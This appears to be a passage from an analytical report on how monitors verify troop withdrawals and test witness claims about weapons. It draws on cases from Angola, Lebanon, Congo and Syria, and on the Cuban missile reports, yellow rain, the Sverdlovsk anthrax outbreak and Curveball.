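The army could know when the monitors were coming, so a street without tanks was hardly evidence for either man's account. The monitors had little time for unannounced return visits. Saudi Arabia withdrew its monitors on 22 January, complaining that Syria had carried out none of the plan, and six days later the League suspended the mission because of the violence.

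### When a joint committee is worth having

| Body | Members | Access | Reporting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third Party Verification Mechanism, Congo | UN and South Africa | Watched the departure, but could not get permission for some sites | Third party reported, and both governments had promised to accept its findings | UN count of 20,941, with a dispute over who remained |
| Joint Security Coordination Mechanism, Congo and Rwanda | Both governments, the US, Qatar, Togo and the African Union Commission | Monitoring on the ground still under discussion in August 2026 | Joint statement by all participants | No finding on Rwandan troops in the August statement |
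| Expanded Joint Verification Mechanism Plus, Congo | Congo's army, M23 and officers from the region | Each side controls entry to its own territory | Reports to a ceasefire oversight body | One mission to Minembwe, with no findings in the press accounts |
| Hodeidah committee, Yemen | Government, Houthis and a UN chair | Houthis controlled the ports | Chair reported to the Security Council through the Secretary-General | UN confirmed a change of guards, but not whom they obeyed |
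| Arab League monitors, Syria | Arab states | Syrian government provided security | Head of mission reported to the League | Monitors contradicted one another |

The best argument for joint committees is that without them, monitors may not get in at all. Congo's three officers who landed in Goma in July 2026 were the first from its army to enter the city since M23 captured it 18 months earlier. M23 probably would not have let them in without members of its own on the team. UN observers have sometimes had free access when counting withdrawals, but only after someone with the power to grant it agreed.

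A committee also gives each side somewhere to take a complaint before resorting to force. The older joint committee in Congo was the only permanent forum where all the recognized parties to the war met. Complaints are most useful to verifiers when they name a place and a time. According to allAfrica, the two sides in the Doha process recognized in August 2026 that they needed a standard way of reporting alleged violations. Rival officers may also notice things that a neutral general would miss, as when a Congolese officer might recognize an M23 commander in police uniform. Once both sides have signed a finding, neither can easily call it enemy propaganda.

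However, the parties can obstruct a joint committee at every stage without openly refusing to cooperate. They can argue about terms of reference, reject a delegate's papers or say that a road is unsafe. Sometimes the danger is real. The head of the UN mission in Congo has raised the risk that GPS jamming poses to flights at Minembwe, according to allAfrica. An outsider can at least note how long a delay lasts and which side gains from it. In Congo, the 72-hour target is of little use if a team needs months to get permission to travel.

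Joint teams can also frighten off the witnesses they need. Verelst and Minde warn that relying too much on armed groups' consent could deter people from speaking freely to the mechanism. According to UN experts and NGOs cited by Africanews, M23 has silenced journalists and human rights activists in areas it controls. A shopkeeper there who might tell a foreign officer in private that soldiers have changed into civilian clothes is much less likely to say so with an M23 officer taking notes beside him.

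The chair could interview residents without either side's delegates present. The committee could also let outside governments start an investigation, and Verelst and Minde recommend clear procedures for this. The parties would have to accept both rules when they set up the committee, because a side with something to hide would have little reason to accept them later.

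## Withdrawals counted by observers with their own access

The UN counted Rwanda's soldiers as they left Congo in 2002, with less than four weeks to prepare. In Angola in 1989, UN observers started with a declared total, a timetable and a list of exits, and they stayed for more than two years.

### Cuban troops leaving Angola, 1989–91

Cuba had supported Angola's government with troops since 1975 in a civil war against UNITA, a rebel movement backed by South Africa and the United States. South Africa would not accept independence for neighbouring Namibia unless the Cubans left. In December 1988 Cuba's ambassador to the UN, Oramas Oliva, sent the Security Council an agreement between Cuba and Angola that put the Cuban force at 50,000 (*Carta de fecha 22 de diciembre de 1988 dirigida al Presidente*, 1988). The agreement required all of them to leave by 1 July 1991 and set targets for several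 earlier dates. The troops also had to move north in two steps, behind the 15th parallel and then the 13th, away from the Namibian border.

The two governments asked the United Nations to watch the troops embark at certain ports and airports, and to check on the ground after each deadline that none remained south of the agreed lines. The first 18 observers reached the capital, Luanda, a week before the first 450 soldiers flew home. By May 1989 there were 70 observers, seven from each of ten countries, according to the United Nations' *Rapport intérimaire du Secrétaire général sur la Mission de vérification* (1989). Teams of eight kept watch around the clock at Luanda's port and airport and at three other ports, and two mobile teams made checks elsewhere.

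The observers recorded arrivals as well as departures, because soldiers also travelled for leave, medical treatment and rotation. If 500 men fly out and 200 replacements land, the force there has shrunk by 300, but a television crew filming the departures would report 500. Outsiders could compare the net figures with the withdrawal timetable.

| Deadline | Soldiers due to have left | Net departures counted by the UN |
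|---|---|---|
| 1 April 1989 | 3,000 | 4,624 |
| 1 November 1989 | 25,000 | 25,510 |
| 1 October 1990 | 38,000 | 35,835 |
| 1 July 1991 | 50,000 | 50,000, by 25 May |

The third count is the final total minus the 14,165 later departures. Both figures appear in the United Nations' *Rapport du Secrétaire général sur la Mission de vérification des Nations Unies* (1991). By this count, the withdrawal was 2,165 soldiers behind schedule in the autumn of 1990. According to the United Nations' later history of the mission, the withdrawal generally ran slightly ahead of the projected figures, so someone who read only the history would miss the delay.

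A suspension probably caused much of it. In January 1990 UNITA killed four Cuban soldiers at a water-supply point, and Cuba and Angola stopped the withdrawal until Cuba received a satisfactory explanation. Cuba announced this openly in a statement that Alarcon de Quesada (1990) sent to the UN in *Letter dated 25 January 1990 from the Permanent Representative of Cuba*. Cuba also reported in the statement that 31,179 soldiers had already gone home. The observers were keeping their own count, so nobody had to rely on Cuba's figure.

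The last 116 Cubans flew out of Luanda on 25 May 1991. The head of the observers, Brazilian general Péricles Ferreira Gomes, told reporters at the airport that they were the last of the force, according to Deseret News' *Last remaining Cuban troops leave Angola*. The final net count was exactly 50,000.

This is very strong evidence that 50,000 Cuban soldiers left, but like the border count at Goma in 2002, it can't show that the army had declared its full strength.

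Other evidence made it less likely that some Cuban troops had secretly stayed behind. Between October 1990 and May 1991 the mission received no reports of confirmed or suspected Cuban troops south of the 13th parallel. UNITA had fighters in the countryside and South Africa had bargained hard for the withdrawal, so both had reason to complain if they saw any. The United Nations also recorded no complaints about Cubans anywhere in Angola after 25 May, but this is weak evidence because its report is dated 6 June, only twelve days later.

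Cuba and Angola cooperated throughout. Their senior liaison officers sat on a joint commission that coordinated the checking and settled problems, and Angola found offices and housing for the observers at the ports. The mission therefore shows how well observers can count a departing army that wants to be seen leaving, but it wasn't much of a test of whether they could do so if the army tried to hide.

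### Libya's departure from the Aouzou Strip, 1994

Chad and Libya had disputed the Aouzou Strip, an area of desert on their border, since 1973. In February 1994 the International Court of Justice ruled for Chad, and Libya agreed to remove its forces and administration by 30 May. The court had defined the boundary by coordinates, so the observers did not have to decide where it lay.

The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General concerning the Agreement on the Implementation* (1994) proposed a mission of nine military observers and six civilian staff for about 40 days. They would have a headquarters at Aouzou and three sectors, and would be free to move and inspect. A joint team of 25 Libyan and 25 Chadian officers supervised the withdrawal itself.

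The joint team first listed the places Libya had to leave and agreed on a schedule. A Libyan officer and a Chadian officer certified each departure while UN observers watched. On 30 May the two governments declared that the withdrawal had taken place "to the satisfaction of both parties" (United Nations, 1994). The chief UN observer signed as a witness. The mission cost $64,471, about a sixth of the estimate.

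Chad's signature was probably stronger evidence of the withdrawal than the UN's. Chad had just won the strip in court, so its officers had no reason to certify that the Libyans had left a post they still held. The certificates would not have covered a post missing from the list, but Chadian officers had helped write the list. The UN observers made it harder for either government to claim later that the other had tricked or bullied it into signing.

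The strip's roughly 4,000 residents would have been awkward witnesses because they depended on Libyan support for their livelihood. Both teams of officers worried about what would happen to them when Libya left.

The mission could be short because its task was narrow. It did not have to guard the border, disarm anyone or stay to see whether the Libyans came back. Chad took over the land and could watch for their return itself.

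### Drawing a line in Lebanon, 2000

In April 2000 Israel told the UN that it would withdraw from southern Lebanon by July, meeting a demand the Security Council had made in 1978. No court had ruled on where Lebanon's border lay, so the UN had to draw a line before it could check whether Israel had withdrawn behind it.

The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the implementation of Security Council resolutions 425* (2000), dated 22 May, set three requirements in advance. Israel had to remove its soldiers and civilian personnel, including from Lebanon's airspace and waters. The detainees in Khiam prison had to be transferred to the Lebanese authorities. The South Lebanon Army (SLA), a Lebanese militia that Israel funded and supplied, had to cease to exist, with its command dissolved, its Israeli supplies ended and its heavy weapons removed. Without this last requirement, Israel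 could have withdrawn its own soldiers and left the SLA in the same positions.

The UN's cartographers could base most of Lebanon's southern border on a boundary that France and Britain had agreed in 1923 and that Israel and Lebanon had reaffirmed in their 1949 armistice. The border between Lebanon and Syria was harder to establish. On 4 May 2000 Lebanon claimed the Shab'a farmlands, which Israel had occupied since 1967, supporting the claim with title deeds and a map dated 1966. Syria's foreign minister backed the claim by telephone.

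But the UN had 81 maps to consult, including ten others issued after 1966 by Lebanese government bodies, among them the army, and all ten put the farmlands in Syria, as did six Syrian government maps. Both governments now had an interest in a larger Israeli withdrawal, so maps they had made before the question arose were better evidence than what they said in May 2000. The UN decided to use the line that already separated the areas of its two peacekeeping forces in the region, and said repeatedly that this did not settle where the border was.

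A second report with the same title, which the United Nations published in June, describes how the cartographers then turned the line on the map into points on the ground. They visited the line separately with Israeli and Lebanese experts, by helicopter and by car. Israel thought the marking was finished on 27 May. Lebanon then supplied coordinates from the 1950s that the UN had not seen, and the UN asked for changes. Israel called the coordinates legally dubious but accepted changes in four places, although this meant dismantling more of its positions. When Israeli experts went to make the changes, they found that the UN wanted more. Israel accepted those too, but complained about "other interested parties".

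Lebanon rejected the line in three places and kept its claim to the farmlands, while Israel objected to it near the town of Metula and elsewhere. But both governments agreed that drawing the line was solely the UN's responsibility and that they would respect it. Without this agreement, Lebanon could have responded to any finding about Israeli soldiers by disputing where the line was.

The United Nations Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL), which had been in the south since 1978, checked the withdrawal. The UN planned to increase the force from 4,513 troops to about 5,600 for the task. UNIFIL patrols visited the positions they knew the Israeli army and the SLA had held, and found them empty. After 22 years in the area, UNIFIL could draw up its own list of positions, which gave it an advantage over the missions in Angola and Congo. On 16 June it confirmed that Israel had withdrawn behind the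 line.

Some of the other findings were less direct. UNIFIL confirmed that the SLA had disbanded. The Israelis had destroyed some of the SLA's heavy weapons or taken them to Israel, but for the rest the UN relied on Lebanon's government, which said that it had collected them or that people who had taken them had handed them in. In the divided village of Ghajar, UNIFIL confirmed that the Israelis had left the Lebanese side, but the UN thought the situation too volatile to station anyone there.

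The confirmation of 16 June was a little early. Lebanon complained that Israeli positions and fences still crossed the line, and UN surveyors found that some did. Israel moved them, and by 24 July the UN reported that Israel had removed all known violations. Lebanon's political interest in finding violations hardly mattered once surveyors could measure the fences' positions on site, and it probably helped by giving Lebanon a strong reason to keep looking.

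Verifying Israel's withdrawal from Lebanon in 2000 could not guarantee that it would last. Israeli aircraft soon returned to Lebanese airspace, and Israeli troops reoccupied the Lebanese side of Ghajar during the 2006 war. Because the withdrawal line still existed, UNIFIL could describe both as violations and say where they happened.

### Syrian soldiers and Syrian agents, 2005

Syria had kept troops in Lebanon since 1976 and had about 14,000 there in early 2005. After a bomb killed the former prime minister Rafik Hariri in February, protests in Beirut and pressure from abroad forced Syria to leave. Syria told the UN on 26 April that its soldiers and intelligence staff had all gone. The UN sent a small team under a Senegalese general, Mouhamadou Kandji, to check.

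The team reported in May that it had found no Syrian soldiers in Lebanon, except possibly a battalion still near Deir al-Ashayr, where the border was unsettled. It could be fairly sure the other soldiers had left, because soldiers need barracks, vehicles and supplies, and it could visit their old positions.

The team was less certain about the intelligence agents. They had left their known offices, but some Lebanese told the team that agents had moved into private flats and the premises of parties friendly to Syria. The team said it could not conclude with certainty that all of them had gone, because much intelligence work is secret.

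The empty offices were weak evidence that every agent had left. Suppose that the known offices would certainly be empty after a complete departure, and that agents who stayed behind would move out of them 90% of the time. Finding the offices empty then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 in favour of a complete departure, which raises its probability from 0.5 to about 0.53. An empty barracks is much stronger evidence that a battalion has left, because several hundred soldiers can't easily hide in flats.

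In June, after a car bomb killed the anti-Syrian journalist Samir Kassir, the UN sent the team back. The team later reported no visible or significant Syrian intelligence presence. The word "visible" accurately limited the finding, but a headline writer could easily drop it. Lebanese who believed that Syria still gave orders in Beirut could accept the team's findings without changing their minds, since Syria could also give those orders through Lebanese officials who had never worked for its intelligence service.

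### Checking official notices in Douma and Zolote

By April 2012 Syria's government had agreed to a ceasefire plan from Kofi Annan, the former UN Secretary-General who was now the envoy to Syria. Under the plan, the government would pull its troops and heavy weapons out of towns. On 21 April the Syrian foreign minister wrote to Annan that the withdrawal was complete.

Only about a dozen UN observers had reached Syria by then. When they went to Douma, a suburb of Damascus, they found tanks still in place. Annan's spokesman said that satellite images also contradicted the letter. The observers refuted the government's claim with that one visit, without a list of Syria's tanks or a map of where the army had been.

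The observers' visits could endanger residents. Annan's spokesman said there were credible reports that security forces had approached residents who had spoken to observers, and had perhaps killed some of them. But the observers could see for themselves whether tanks were in the street, without asking anyone to talk.

The notices at Zolote, in eastern Ukraine, were more accurate. In September 2016 Ukraine, Russia and the OSCE agreed on three areas, each about two kilometres by two, where the Ukrainian army and Russian-backed forces would each move back. The two sides left the Zolote area on 1 October 2016 but later returned to positions inside it.

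The two sides tried again to disengage on 29 October 2019. Both sent OSCE monitors written notices of the disengagement, and the monitors also watched the soldiers and equipment leave. Although interested parties wrote the notices, the monitors could use them to learn when to come and what to look for. If a notice gave Tuesday as the day soldiers would leave a trench, a monitor could stand nearby that day and check whether they left.

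An editor who had only the notices should have been cautious, since both sides had already gone back on an earlier disengagement. With the monitors' account, she could report the departure with some confidence, but she could not say it would last. The OSCE kept monitors in eastern Ukraine until 2022. Russia refused to extend their mandate that March, weeks after it launched its full-scale invasion.

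### What ends with UNIFIL

UNIFIL has lasted almost half a century. In August 2025 the Security Council unanimously extended its mandate one last time, to 31 December 2026, and gave it a year after that to leave. It will stop monitoring while Israeli troops are again in southern Lebanon, so there may be no similar force to check the next withdrawal there.

The Blue Line, which dates from 2000, will remain, but several kinds of work along it will end. UNIFIL patrols the Lebanese side, marks the line with blue barrels, looks into reported crossings, records Israeli flights and carries messages between armies that don't speak to each other directly. Its findings also go into regular reports to the Security Council. A nearby force that keeps its own records makes it easier to settle disputes like the one over which of the 2026 pilot zones had ever held Israeli troops.

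In the autumn of 2025, its surveyors measured a concrete wall that Israel had built near the village of Yaroun. They found that it crossed the Blue Line and cut Lebanese people off from more than 4,000 square metres of their country. Israel denied that the wall crossed the line. Residents could have reported that there was a new wall and that they could no longer reach some fields, but determining the exact position of the line required the coordinates and the right instruments.

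Israel wanted UNIFIL to go. It argued that the force had failed to stop Hezbollah from arming itself in the south, and a good deal of evidence supports that claim. In December 2018 Israel announced that it had found tunnels dug from Lebanon. UNIFIL, which had not found them itself, then confirmed that some of them crossed the line. The force generally could not search private property without the Lebanese army, and local people sometimes blocked its patrols, so it was much better able to report a wall or an army post than a rocket in a garage.

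The United States took a similar view and said in 2025 that it would not support another extension. It preferred to rely on the Lebanese army and on the ceasefire committee it chairs. That committee can pass complaints along quickly, but it includes the Lebanese and Israeli armies, the two parties being checked, and the United States is Israel's closest ally.

Lebanon had asked for the force to stay. Its prime minister, Nawaf Salam, later proposed a smaller UN presence to follow it. This could work through the UN Truce Supervision Organization, whose unarmed observers have been in the region since 1948 under a separate mandate, or it could resemble the force that monitors the ceasefire between Israel and Syria on the Golan Heights. Lebanon has an interest in having foreigners record what Israel does on Lebanese land, though it might be less keen on a thorough search for Hezbollah's weapons.

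European states supplied many of UNIFIL's troops and were more reluctant to see it end. France drafted the resolution that gave the force its last extension. In December 2025 Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, said his country was ready to stay in Lebanon after UNIFIL ended, and Lebanon's president, Joseph Aoun, welcomed the idea of European troops remaining. The Security Council also asked the Secretary-General to suggest, by June 2026, how the UN could still help monitor the Blue Line.

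These proposals would preserve different parts of the work. A few dozen unarmed observers could visit a fence and measure where it stood, but they could not patrol the whole line every day. European troops invited by Lebanon could patrol more of it, but they would answer to their own governments and would not automatically have to report to the Security Council. Israel moved its fences in 2000 because it had agreed to respect a line that only the UN could draw, and it has made no such agreement with Italy or France.

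## Arms-control claims by witnesses, tested against physical evidence

UN surveyors in Lebanon could settle an argument about a fence by measuring where it stood. Claims about secret weapons are harder to settle because their owner can move, hide or destroy the weapons before independent investigators arrive. In Cuba, Southeast Asia, the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and Iraq, investigators eventually obtained photographs, samples, medical records or access to the sites, which let them check what witnesses had said.

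### Missile reports from Cuba

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union secretly began shipping nuclear missiles to Cuba. According to an often-cited figure, the CIA received some 3,500 reports of missiles from people on the island, of which only eight, or about one in 440, were any good.

The eight reports come from the CIA's *Handling of Intelligence Information During the Cuban Arms Build-up* (1962), which the agency's inspector general wrote a few weeks after the crisis. The 3,500 are probably the reports that a three-man team searched, about 1,700 from the clandestine service and 1,800 from the office that questioned refugees. Most had nothing to do with missiles. Between 23 August and 14 October, 85 reports concerned suspected missile activity, and officials considered eight of those, about one in eleven, especially significant as signs of offensive missiles. Many of the others correctly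 described anti-aircraft missiles, which the Soviets had also sent.

Keeley (2022), in *HUMINT Reports Raised Suspicions about Soviet Missiles in Cuba*, argues that critics should judge the CIA's agents by what they reported once the missiles had arrived. Before July 1962 the agency had filed 282 reports of missile activity in Cuba, all of which were false or misread something else. War on the Rocks' *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba* cites a count of more than 200 reports of atomic weapons and ballistic missiles from before January 1962, months before the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, thought of sending any. These counts show how often such reports appear when there are no missiles. The likelihood ratio also depends on how often they appear when missiles are present, which these counts don't measure.

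The best of the September reports contained details that an analyst could check. One refugee had seen a convoy of 20 Soviet trucks in Havana on the night of 12 September, pulling trailers 65 to 70 feet long with canvas-covered loads. The refugee's sketches matched photographs of a Soviet surface-to-surface missile. Another refugee described a convoy on 17 September on the road to San Cristóbal, west of Havana. At least two of the eight reports, taken together, pointed to San Cristóbal as a place to photograph, and on 14 October a U-2 spy plane found a missile site there.

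Historians disagree about when the missiles arrived, so it is unclear whether the first convoy could have carried any. Keeley puts their arrival at 8 or 9 September, while *The Cuban Missile*, another account of the crisis, dates the arrival of the first medium-range missiles at the port of Mariel to 15 September. If none had landed earlier at another port, the Havana convoy was carrying something else, and the report of missiles in it was mistaken, though it helped to find the missiles that were in Cuba.

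Expectations also affected how people in Washington read the reports. A source in Cuba said that Soviet personnel had unloaded rockets more than 20 metres long at Mariel on 19 September. CIA headquarters circulated the report with a comment that the rockets were more likely to be anti-aircraft missiles, which are about 10 metres long. The inspector general found that headquarters had no more evidence about the cargo than its officers in the field did. It had an official estimate that the Soviets probably wouldn't send offensive missiles, and photographs taken in August, before any had arrived.

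For several weeks no photograph supported the reports, but this was weak evidence against them, because the flights approved on 10 September avoided western Cuba. In August the agency's director had also told his staff to check informants' reports against aerial photographs. Analysts heard this instruction by word of mouth and came to mistake it for a ban on publishing anything that photographs had not confirmed.

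Refugees sometimes reported weapons before aircraft photographed them. An American assessment from October 1962, later published by the State Department, mentions several refugee reports of short-range tactical missiles called FROGs, none of which had yet been photographed. A low-flying aircraft photographed a FROG launcher on 25 October.

### Counting the missiles out

On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles and let the United Nations verify that they had gone. He had not consulted Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, who refused to let inspectors in. A memorandum of 29 October, reprinted in CIA's *Part III The Aftermath*, gave the United States a partial baseline by listing the missile equipment it knew of in Cuba. But U.S. aircraft had photographed only 33 missiles, and Soviet negotiators said there were 42.

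The two governments agreed to check the missiles at sea. Soviet crews pulled back the canvas on their decks, and American ships and aircraft came close enough to count 42 missiles. Like the border count of Rwandan soldiers in 2002, this could not show that the declared total was complete. But the declaration was fairly good evidence that it was, because a government planning to keep some missiles back would have had little reason to admit to nine that the other side had not seen.

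The count included only what the crews uncovered. Nuclear warheads travelled out of sight, and the Americans never inspected them. Decades later, Russian participants disclosed that Cuba had also held dozens of warheads for short-range weapons, which the Americans had not known about during the crisis.

Coleman's *The Missiles of November, December, January, February* recounts that on 17 November the CIA's director, John McCone, warned President Kennedy that the United States still had a missile problem in Cuba. Cuban exiles were saying that the Soviets had hidden missiles in caves. In January 1963 the State Department's *Memorandum for the record, January 9* expressed doubt that strategic missiles were in caves, but conceded that aerial photographs couldn't rule it out.

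The memorandum also said that weekly photographic coverage of the whole island would reveal any effort to bring in new strategic missiles or make old ones ready for use. A missile in a cave poses little threat until someone brings out launchers, fuel trucks and a crew, which are visible from the air. The memorandum allowed that smaller missiles might be in caves, so an exile who had watched soldiers push a missile into a cave could have been telling the truth but wrong about what kind it was.

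### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused Soviet-backed forces of attacking people in Laos and Cambodia with toxins. Most of the witnesses were Hmong, a highland people, many of whom had fought in a CIA-backed army and then fled to Thailand. They said aircraft had sprayed a yellow substance that fell like rain, and they handed in leaves and bark with yellow spots. Two official reports listed about 400 attacks, some with hundreds of deaths.

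*The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) reviews the evidence, including declassified American records. Meselson and Robinson had a stake in the answer, because both had disputed the charge for years and Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had championed the main rival explanation. But much of their evidence against the charge comes from telegrams that American officials sent home from Thailand.

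In October 1979 an American army medical team interviewed 38 Hmong refugees. Its interpreters chose only people who said they had witnessed chemical attacks, and its questionnaire began by asking how the person's health had been before "this incident". Suppose no attack took place, but one refugee in 20 sincerely believed he had survived a gas attack. A random sample of 38 refugees would include about two such people, while a sample chosen the way these interpreters chose theirs would consist entirely of them.

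A joint team from the State and Defense Departments, which started work in November 1983, was more careful. It questioned people who had given earlier interviews again and asked others from the same place what they remembered. A man who had previously said he saw attacks on a village now said he had been in the jungle and had heard about them. Another man described gassing when he was with other Hmong but denied it when interviewed alone. A resistance leader who had lived for eight years on the slopes of Phu Bia, the mountain where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly taken place, had seen no sign of an attack.

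The team also questioned three families whose houses had stood ten metres apart in one village, and they could not agree on the date of an attack to within four months. The team noted that Hmong people counted time by seasons, yet many earlier interview records gave an exact day. Haig's report used such dates to claim that military activity matched the time and place of every reported lethal attack. Interviewers or interpreters had probably pressed people for a date, and the resulting precision made the testimony look stronger than it was.

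The team judged that the refugees were generally not "accurate reporters of reality", although it did not think they were lying. It concluded that their stories needed corroboration, preferably from physical evidence.

### Testing the yellow spots

In January 1982 a British government scientist put a sample under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries later examined at least 100 samples and found the same in all of them. American officials responded that the attackers had added pollen to the poison to help it stay in the lungs. If so, the pollen should have looked like a manufactured ingredient. Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that it came from plant families common in Southeast Asia and that no two spots had the same mixture, even on a single leaf.

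Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist who had studied wild bees in Thailand, heard a description of the spots in April 1983 and concluded that they were bee faeces. In a debate that November, printed in The Harvard Crimson's *Bumblebees or the Soviet Union?* (1983), Meselson argued that the spots had the colour, diameter and density of bee droppings and covered areas of a similar size. But nobody in the debate could point to an entomologist who knew whether the region's wild honeybees defecated in large groups, and bees defecating one at a time could hardly explain a yellow rain.

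Seeley, Meselson and a Thai bee expert, Pongthep Akratanakul, went to Thailand in March 1984 to find out. Near Chiang Mai they saw great numbers of bees leave their nests and fly too high to be easily noticed, dropping hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more. A press report from that April, *Scientists call “yellow rain” claim a lot of old bee faeces*, describes a five-minute shower that left about 200 spots per square metre on the researchers' clothes and Land Rover. The American government's team also saw showers a few weeks later. When investigators showed bee droppings to Hmong who said they had witnessed attacks, some identified the droppings as the poison.

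Some Chinese villagers had made the same mistake in 1976, when yellow drops fell on parts of Jiangsu province and they said that aircraft had sprayed poison. Scientists from Nanjing University found local pollen in the drops and attributed them to bees. Their article appeared in 1977, but Western investigators of yellow rain did not learn of it until 1983.

The toxin evidence came almost entirely from one laboratory at the University of Minnesota, which reported trichothecene toxins in nearly 40% of about 80 blood and urine samples from alleged victims. A later army intelligence report listed positive results for 24 of 146 people (about 16%) who were supposed to be unexposed. Taken at face value, those two rates still give a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 in favour of exposure.

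The positive results are hard to take at face value, however. The Minnesota laboratory had worked for years with much larger amounts of the same toxins, so traces could have contaminated the samples. An American army laboratory tested 251 environmental samples from alleged attacks and found no trichothecenes, and British, French and Swedish laboratories found none either. In experiments on monkeys, the main breakdown product of one of these toxins left the blood so fast that a test was useful for only about six hours, but many refugees had walked for weeks before anyone took their blood.

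### Those who still defend the charge

The army's medical intelligence centre argued that the more careful team had arrived too late, because most attacks had stopped by 1983, and that the toxins had decayed before other laboratories tested for them. The point about timing is reasonable, but it can't explain why people changed their accounts of earlier attacks, or why the man from Phu Bia had seen none. Meselson and Robinson answer the argument about decay by noting that the pure toxins are stable, and that nobody seems to have shown them decaying under the laboratories' storage conditions.

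Two outside researchers, Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer, also sided with the accusers. They reanalysed declassified American records in 2007 and judged that the evidence strongly but not conclusively supported the claim that chemical or biological weapons had been used. The bee explanation accounts for the yellow spots, but a minority of refugees described red, green, black or white substances, and the explanation can't rule out that some aircraft released a poison.

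If aircraft did spread toxins, other traces should exist. More than half of the interviews summarized in Haig's report mentioned rockets, and refugees collected many samples of the supposed poison, yet nobody recovered an authenticated chemical munition. A retired CIA officer wrote that he and his colleagues had questioned hundreds of Vietnamese defectors and prisoners, and that none had mentioned anything like yellow rain. Bees, disease and ordinary weapons, including tear gas, are therefore much better supported as explanations than toxins are.

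According to Distillations, a magazine on the history of science, the United States never retracted the accusation, and the scientists' conclusion is still a sore subject among the Hmong. This is probably partly because people take the conclusion as a denial of what the Hmong suffered. Pathet Lao and Vietnamese forces did attack Hmong villages from the air, and many people fell ill and died. A witness could be right about all of that even if they were mistaken about the yellow spots.

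### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In early 1980, reports of an anthrax epidemic in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people, reached the Western press, including an émigré magazine in Frankfurt. American agencies said a military laboratory had accidentally released anthrax spores, while Soviet officials blamed tainted meat.

Meselson investigated this case as well. In 1988 two Soviet physicians came to the United States and described 96 patients, 79 with intestinal anthrax and 17 with anthrax of the skin. Of the 96, 64 had died. The physicians attributed the outbreak to sick livestock south of the city. The Western scientists who met them, including Meselson, thought this explanation was plausible but needed more evidence. It was partly true, since animals south of the city had died of anthrax.

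Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues were finally able to visit Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993, and reported their findings in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994). Local doctors told them that the KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records. But the researchers obtained an official list of 68 people who had died, drawn up to compensate their families. They compared it with gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies and surviving hospital lists. They ended up with data on 66 deaths and 11 survivors.

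The list gave them a far better sample than the army had in Thailand, because it included families whether or not they had a theory about the laboratory. The interviewers visited relatives and friends of 43 of the dead. Meselson had worried about how people would react, but he told Brickley, in *Matthew Meselson*, that everybody had given the interviewers "tea and cake". The interviews were meant to establish where each victim had worked and been before falling ill, which relatives and friends could answer without having an opinion about the cause.

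The researchers mapped where 66 victims had probably been during the day in the first week of April, and placed 57 of them in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from the military microbiology facility, Compound 19, to the southern edge of the city. Three more victims lived in the strip but worked elsewhere. Nine people at first looked like exceptions because they neither lived nor regularly worked in that part of the city, but five of them had attended army reserve classes in the strip that week. One family had a diary showing that the classes began on Monday 2 April.

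The researchers then checked wind records from the city's airport, which they obtained from an archive in Colorado. If spores had escaped from the compound, the wind should have blown along the strip at some time after the reservists arrived and before the first victim fell ill on 4 April. The records showed such a wind for most of 2 April and at no other time in that period. During the rest of April, it blew from that direction in fewer than 2% of the readings. Six villages where livestock had died of anthrax lay on the same line, the farthest about 50 kilometres from the compound.

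The meat explanation can't easily account for any of this. People buy meat near home, at work and in markets all over a city, so there is no reason for infections from meat to fall along the wind's path. The earliest animal deaths with a documented diagnosis were on 5 April, a day after the first recorded human illness. In the farthest village, owners of sheep that had died said nobody there had caught anthrax, although villagers would have been among the first to handle bad meat.

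Three of the six victims who lived and worked outside the strip had jobs that could have taken them there, such as driving a truck, but the researchers had too little information to determine where one of the others had been. They also could not explain why nobody under 24 had caught the disease.

The map shows where the spores came from, but not what the laboratory was doing with them. Officials there said they had been developing a vaccine and knew of no leak. The researchers estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped, which is too little to show the scale of the work. Kanatjan Alibekov, once a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, told Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter. He was in a good position to hear about the accident, but he was probably repeating what others had told him, so his explanation of the leak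 is less certain than the fact that it happened.

### Curveball

In 2000 and 2001, German intelligence officers questioned an Iraqi defector whom the Americans code-named Curveball. He said he had helped build biological weapons laboratories mounted on trucks. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations Security Council that Iraq had such laboratories. According to the National Security Archive, two official investigations later found that this claim relied mainly on information the CIA had obtained indirectly from Curveball.

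Curveball's account passed through German interviewers, American military intelligence and CIA analysts before it reached Powell. Five senior German officials said in the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’* that Curveball had never claimed to make germ weapons or to have seen anybody else do so, and that the Americans had exaggerated. The Germans had a reason to shift blame, but another government could have checked their complaint against the interview records.

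Curveball's detailed account named six sites where Iraq might be hiding the trucks, according to Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*, a critical compilation of the prewar claims. A liar can supply convincing detail as easily as an honest witness can, but detail is useful because someone can check it. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reports that postwar investigators found he had been outside Iraq at times when he claimed to have taken part in weapons work.

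Physical evidence contradicted one detail of Curveball's account before the war. He had described trucks driving in and out of a building at Djerf al-Nadaf, near Baghdad, but satellite images from 2001 showed a wall across the route. Some analysts suggested that the wall was temporary or that the Iraqis had put it there to deceive them. United Nations inspectors visited in February 2003 and found a solid wall and no trace of biological agents. The analysts had defended the claim by adding an assumption, as the officials had when they decided that the pollen was part of the poison.

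A report that contractors had built working equipment to Curveball's design also reassured American officials. *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) describes an investigation by the arms-control specialist Milton Leitenberg, who concluded that the equipment had existed only as drawings. Even a working copy would have shown only that such a truck was possible. A refugee's sketch of a missile in Cuba raised the same problem, and in that case the Americans sent an aircraft to look for the missile itself.

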